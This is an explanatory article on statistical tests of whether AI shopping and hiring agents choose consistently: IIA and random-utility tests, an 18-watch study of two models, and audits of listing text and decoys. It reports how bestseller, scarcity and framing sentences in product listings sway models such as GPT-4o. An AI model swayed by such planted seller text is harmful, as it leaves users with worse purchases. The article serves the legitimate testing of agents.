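In simulations, these tests have often rejected data that Luce's rule generated, even in very large samples, and have often missed real violations. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) reviews these simulations. A tester who controls the listings should therefore compare the odds directly.

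With many menus, the tester can fit one weight per option and compare the predicted counts with the observed ones. The comparison can use the chi-squared test that *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) describes for judgements of similarity. For example, three laptops make four menus of two or more, and the shares on those menus contain five independent numbers. Luce's rule has two free parameters, so three degrees of freedom remain for testing it.

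Seshadri and Ugander prove that any test of Luce's rule on every possible menu requires many choices. A violation might occur on any menu, so a test that guards against the worst case has to cover them all. Their lower bound on the number of choices grows with the square root of the menus' combined size, apart from factors that depend on how the menus overlap. When the test covers every menu, going from 10 laptops to 20 multiplies the bound by about 23, and going from 20 to 40 multiplies it by about 860. The bound has an unknown constant, so it shows how fast the number of choices needed grows but not how many runs a particular test needs.

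The bound is much lower for a limited set of menus. If the test covers only pairs, the bound grows in proportion to the number of options. If it covers only a single loop of pairs (A and B, B and C, and so on back to A), the bound doesn't grow at all, and Seshadri and Ugander suggest such a loop when data are scarce. But a loop of pairs would not suit a tester worried about decoys, since a pair never includes a third option. That tester would do better to use a short list of three-option menus, though the result won't show how the agent chooses from other menus.

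### When regularity is not enough

The first section gave an example, with four options, of an agent that satisfies regularity but fits no random utility model. For a shopping agent, three products are enough, because "buy nothing" counts as the fourth option. *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model* (Berbeglia, 2018) gives such a case, adapted from Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter.

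| Products on offer | Buys nothing | Buys each product |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 50% | 50% |
| Any two | 40% | 30% |
| All three | 25% | 25% |

In the table, no existing option's share rises when a product joins the menu, but a fixed distribution of rankings still can't produce these shares. When product 1 is the only product on the menu, adding either product 2 or product 3 lowers the share of "buy nothing" by 10 points, and adding both lowers it by 25. With a fixed distribution of rankings, adding both could lower it by at most 20 points, because each ranking that switches away from buying nothing must put product 2 or product 3 above it.

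Written as a sum, the same check is 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.25 = −0.05. The *Block–Marschak inequalities* require every sum of this kind to be zero or more. If the tester knows the shares on every menu, a random utility model fits them if and only if all the inequalities hold. With 18 options, there are about 2.4 million inequalities.

Real data never cover every menu and always contain noise, so researchers measure a distance instead. They search all random utility models for the one whose predicted shares come closest to the observed shares, then calculate

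distance = √(sum of (observed share − predicted share)²),

where the sum covers every option on every tested menu. The distance is zero if some random utility model fits perfectly. To find out whether chance could explain a positive distance, they resample the data thousands of times and repeat the search.

### Eighteen Apple Watches

*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, November 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on AI systems. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash chose from menus drawn from a set of 18 Apple Watches. The test used every menu of two or three watches and a 3% sample of the larger ones, 8,807 menus in all. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order, for a total of 17.6 million answers per model.

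Eighteen watches can be ranked in 6.4 quadrillion ways, and older methods had not finished the calculation after 24 hours. The researchers' method, whose code is public, took about two minutes per model, including 10,000 resamples.

| Model | Distance | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.39 | 11.94 to 14.84 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.22 | 5.45 to 8.99 | 0.000 |

Neither model's choices fit any random utility model. Chance variation in the answers would rarely produce a distance above about 1.4 for GPT-6 Luna or 1.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

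A distance of 13.39 is hard to interpret, partly because the distance grows as a tester adds menus. Spread evenly over the 8,807 menus, it is equivalent to moving about 10 percentage points of the choices on each menu from one watch to another. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the equivalent is about 5 points. These are averages, and a tester can't tell from the distance whether the models were slightly off on every menu or far off on a few. The tester also can't tell which watches gained, or whether decoys, compromises or something else caused the shifts.

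Chang and colleagues report that the difference between the models is significant at the 10% level, but it may partly reflect how randomly each model chooses. Judging by the widths of the intervals, two answers to the same menu seem to have differed about 71% of the time for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 48% of the time for GPT-6 Luna. A model that chooses more randomly has less room to depart from a random utility model, and one that chose entirely at random would have a distance of zero from it.

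The test's main limitation is that it had no user, so it provides little evidence about harm. The prompt told the model that it was buying a watch for itself and was not an assistant. The model had to name one watch without explaining why, and it could not decline to buy. Without a user's needs, nobody can say which watch was the right choice or how much harm a switch did. The study shows that two recent models lack stable rankings of their own. This is a reason to test shopping agents built on them, but the study can't replace those tests.

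Failing to reject a random utility model doesn't prove that an agent is consistent. When Chang and colleagues applied their method to a pilot dataset of people choosing among 25 options, the p-value was about 0.14. With random subsets of 13 of those options, it was typically about 0.42. A test with few options can easily miss a violation that one with more options would find.

### Putting a price on the shift

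A tester can express the size of a violation in money by adapting a method from *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026). In that paper, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured how strongly a sentence in a product listing sways a shopping model. They took two products with the same price, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, until the model chose it only half the time. They call this premium the sentence's *price-equivalent*. Each product carried the sentence equally often and appeared in each position equally often.

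The table gives their results for GPT-4o choosing headphones.

| Added text | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Bestseller with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Neutral sentence | About 100% | 2.0% |
| Few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 72% | 22.3% |

The first two rows look the same at equal prices, but the bestseller claim is worth about $17 on a $130 product and the neutral sentence less than $3. The last two rows reverse order when ranked by dollar value. Scarcity wins more often than the favourable wording when prices are equal, but a small price rise cancels its effect.

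The tester would measure a decoy's effect by how much A's price can rise before A's share on {A, B, D} falls back to what it was on {A, B}. The decoy's price has to rise along with A's, because otherwise the decoy is no longer worse than A in every respect once A costs more than $1,200. In the previous section's invented example, the decoy raised A's share about as much as a $20 price cut would, or 1.8% of A's price. Buecheler and colleagues treat anything below 3% as too small for their audit to resolve, so measuring an effect that small would take finer price steps and more runs.

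A price-equivalent depends on both the strength of the influence and the agent's sensitivity to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more. It also kept choosing products with a bestseller claim at more than twice the price, which is better evidence of its insensitivity to price than of the claim's influence. Buecheler and colleagues therefore recommend a control with no added text, in which only the price changes.

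Position can distort the measurement too. If two products are each listed first half the time, an agent that always picks the first listing will choose them equally often and appear indifferent between them. The researchers used the same method to measure the value of the first position. It was worth at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro.

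The figures are approximate. Rewording the task moved the price-equivalents of strong claims by up to about 8 points, and the value of the bestseller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. With Jev, the same claim was worth 2% when the researchers sent the listings as ordinary text and 10.8% when they sent structured data. A tester should therefore use many products and present them in the format the deployed agent receives.

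A decoy's price-equivalent measures the advantage it gives a seller, not the user's loss. To estimate that loss as in the previous section, the tester has to state the user's trade-off in the request, for example by saying what an hour of battery life is worth.

### What live records can show

A company that runs a shopping agent already has records of thousands of choices, but they are a poor substitute for an experiment because different users see different menus. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) illustrates this with people choosing a pet. Dog people, who make up three-quarters of the population, choose the dog three times in four, and cat people choose it one time in four, whether or not fish are available. But cat people usually see only a cat and a dog, while dog people usually see a fish as well.

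As a result, dog people make up 50% of those who see the short menu and 90% of those who see the long one. The dog's share is 50% on the short menu and 70% on the long one, so the records violate regularity even though the fish has no effect on anyone.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of matching can produce any pattern of shares, even if every chooser obeys Luce's rule. So without information about the choosers, no analysis of the records can show whether the menu influenced the choices or merely reflected who was choosing.

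Information about users can help explain apparent context effects. Two surveys of travel in San Francisco contain violations of regularity, and researchers have often used them to test models of context effects. Tomlinson and colleagues no longer found significant evidence of such effects after accounting for travellers' characteristics. The menus depended on those characteristics, since the data list walking only for trips under four miles and driving only for people with a licence and a car.

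Another remedy gives each record a weight of

1 / P(this menu, given what the records show about the user).

In the pet example, the weights bring the dog's share to 62.5% on both menus, the true average. The method works only if every type of user has some chance of seeing every menu, and if the records include everything about users that affected both the menus and the choices. Tomlinson and colleagues applied it to hotel bookings on Expedia, where it weakened the apparent context effects of price but didn't eliminate them. The records covered details such as the number of children in the party, but these can't capture all of a traveller's tastes, so the remaining effects may or may not be real.

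An agent's operator has an advantage over researchers who study people, because an agent can repeat a choice. The operator can take a logged request, restore the pages that the agent read, remove one unchosen option and run the agent again without placing an order. Repeating this many times with and without the option gives the operator a proper experiment based on a real request. Even without reruns, the operator can use logs to see how often real pages contain decoys or duplicate listings, and so decide which menus are worth testing.

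### Separating errors from good reasons

Even a clear violation doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) shows that when paying attention takes effort, a chooser can make the best use of its attention and still break regularity. In a simpler example with invented numbers, an agent is choosing a laptop for a user whose flights are equally likely to be long or short. Finding out which it will be costs the equivalent of $10. The table shows each laptop's value to the user minus its price.

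| Laptop | Long flights | Short flights |
|---|---|---|
| A | $110 | $80 |
| B | $100 | $100 |
| Third laptop | $50 | $160 |

When only A and B are on offer, finding out whether the flights are long or short isn't worth $10, so the agent buys B. When the third laptop is added, finding out is worth the $10, and the agent buys A if the flights are long and the third laptop if they are short. A's share rises from zero to 50%, and the user is better off.

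Controls can separate such cases from errors. The tester keeps the same two menus and removes the possible justification.

| Possible justification | Control | If the justification is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| The menu carries information | State that information with both menus and draw the menus at random | The shift disappears |
| Checking details is costly | Give the result of the check with both menus | The shift disappears |
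| Comparisons improve uncertain estimates | Give more accurate scores for A and B | The shift shrinks |
| The user's own list reveals their tastes | Say that a computer chose the list at random | The shift disappears |
| A social norm or shared resource matters | Remove the fact behind it, such as other people waiting | The shift disappears |

In the flight example, an agent that already knows the flights are long buys A from either menu, and one that already knows they are short never buys A. If the two cases are equally common, A's share of purchases is 50% on both menus.

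The extra information can also make the agent favor A or B more strongly, so the tester should adjust the prices until the agent again picks each about half the time on the short menu before adding the decoy. If the decoy still raises A's share when the agent has exact figures, a stated trade-off and randomly drawn menus, the shift is very likely an error.

### Testing duties for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects, or gives high scores to, people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The law doesn't require the auditor to test whether adding or removing an applicant changes how the tool ranks the others.

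Such an audit can easily miss menu dependence. If a tool selects 10% of the men and 10% of the women, the audit shows no difference, even if many of them were selected only because the pool included a weaker copy of their application. If decoys helped men and women equally often, the audit could also miss the pattern that Valkanova and Yordanov found with GPT-3.5, where a decoy helped only candidates of its own gender.

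The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk. It requires providers to test such systems against metrics they define in advance, and to make them suitably accurate and robust. A provider could choose regularity as one of those metrics, but the Act doesn't require it to. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

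Other places have their own rules on automated hiring, so we can't tell from these two laws whether any place requires a menu test. An employer who wants one can require it in the supplier's contract, along with notice before the model changes.
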